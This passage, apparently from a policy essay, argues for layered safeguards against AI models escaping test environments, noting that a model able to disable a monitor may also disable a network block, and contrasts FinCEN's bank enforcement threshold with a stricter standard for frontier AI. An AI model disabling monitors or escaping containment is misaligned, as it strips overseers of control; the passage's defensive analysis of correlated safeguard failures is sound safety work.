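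Developers can also use several safeguards, so that a model can't escape just because one of them fails. If a monitor misses 5% of escape attempts and a network block fails to stop 5%, both will fail in one attempt in 400, provided the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because a model that can disable the monitor may also be able to disable the block. Similarly, a second bank reviewer who copies the first adds no protection. Auditors should therefore test the safeguards together as well as one at a time.

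FinCEN plans to reserve major action for "significant or systemic" failures. This is reasonable for banks, where isolated mistakes are inevitable and usually have limited effects, but regulators should not copy it for frontier AI. If a model escaped from a test environment even once, that would be reason enough to stop using it until the developer understood how it got out.
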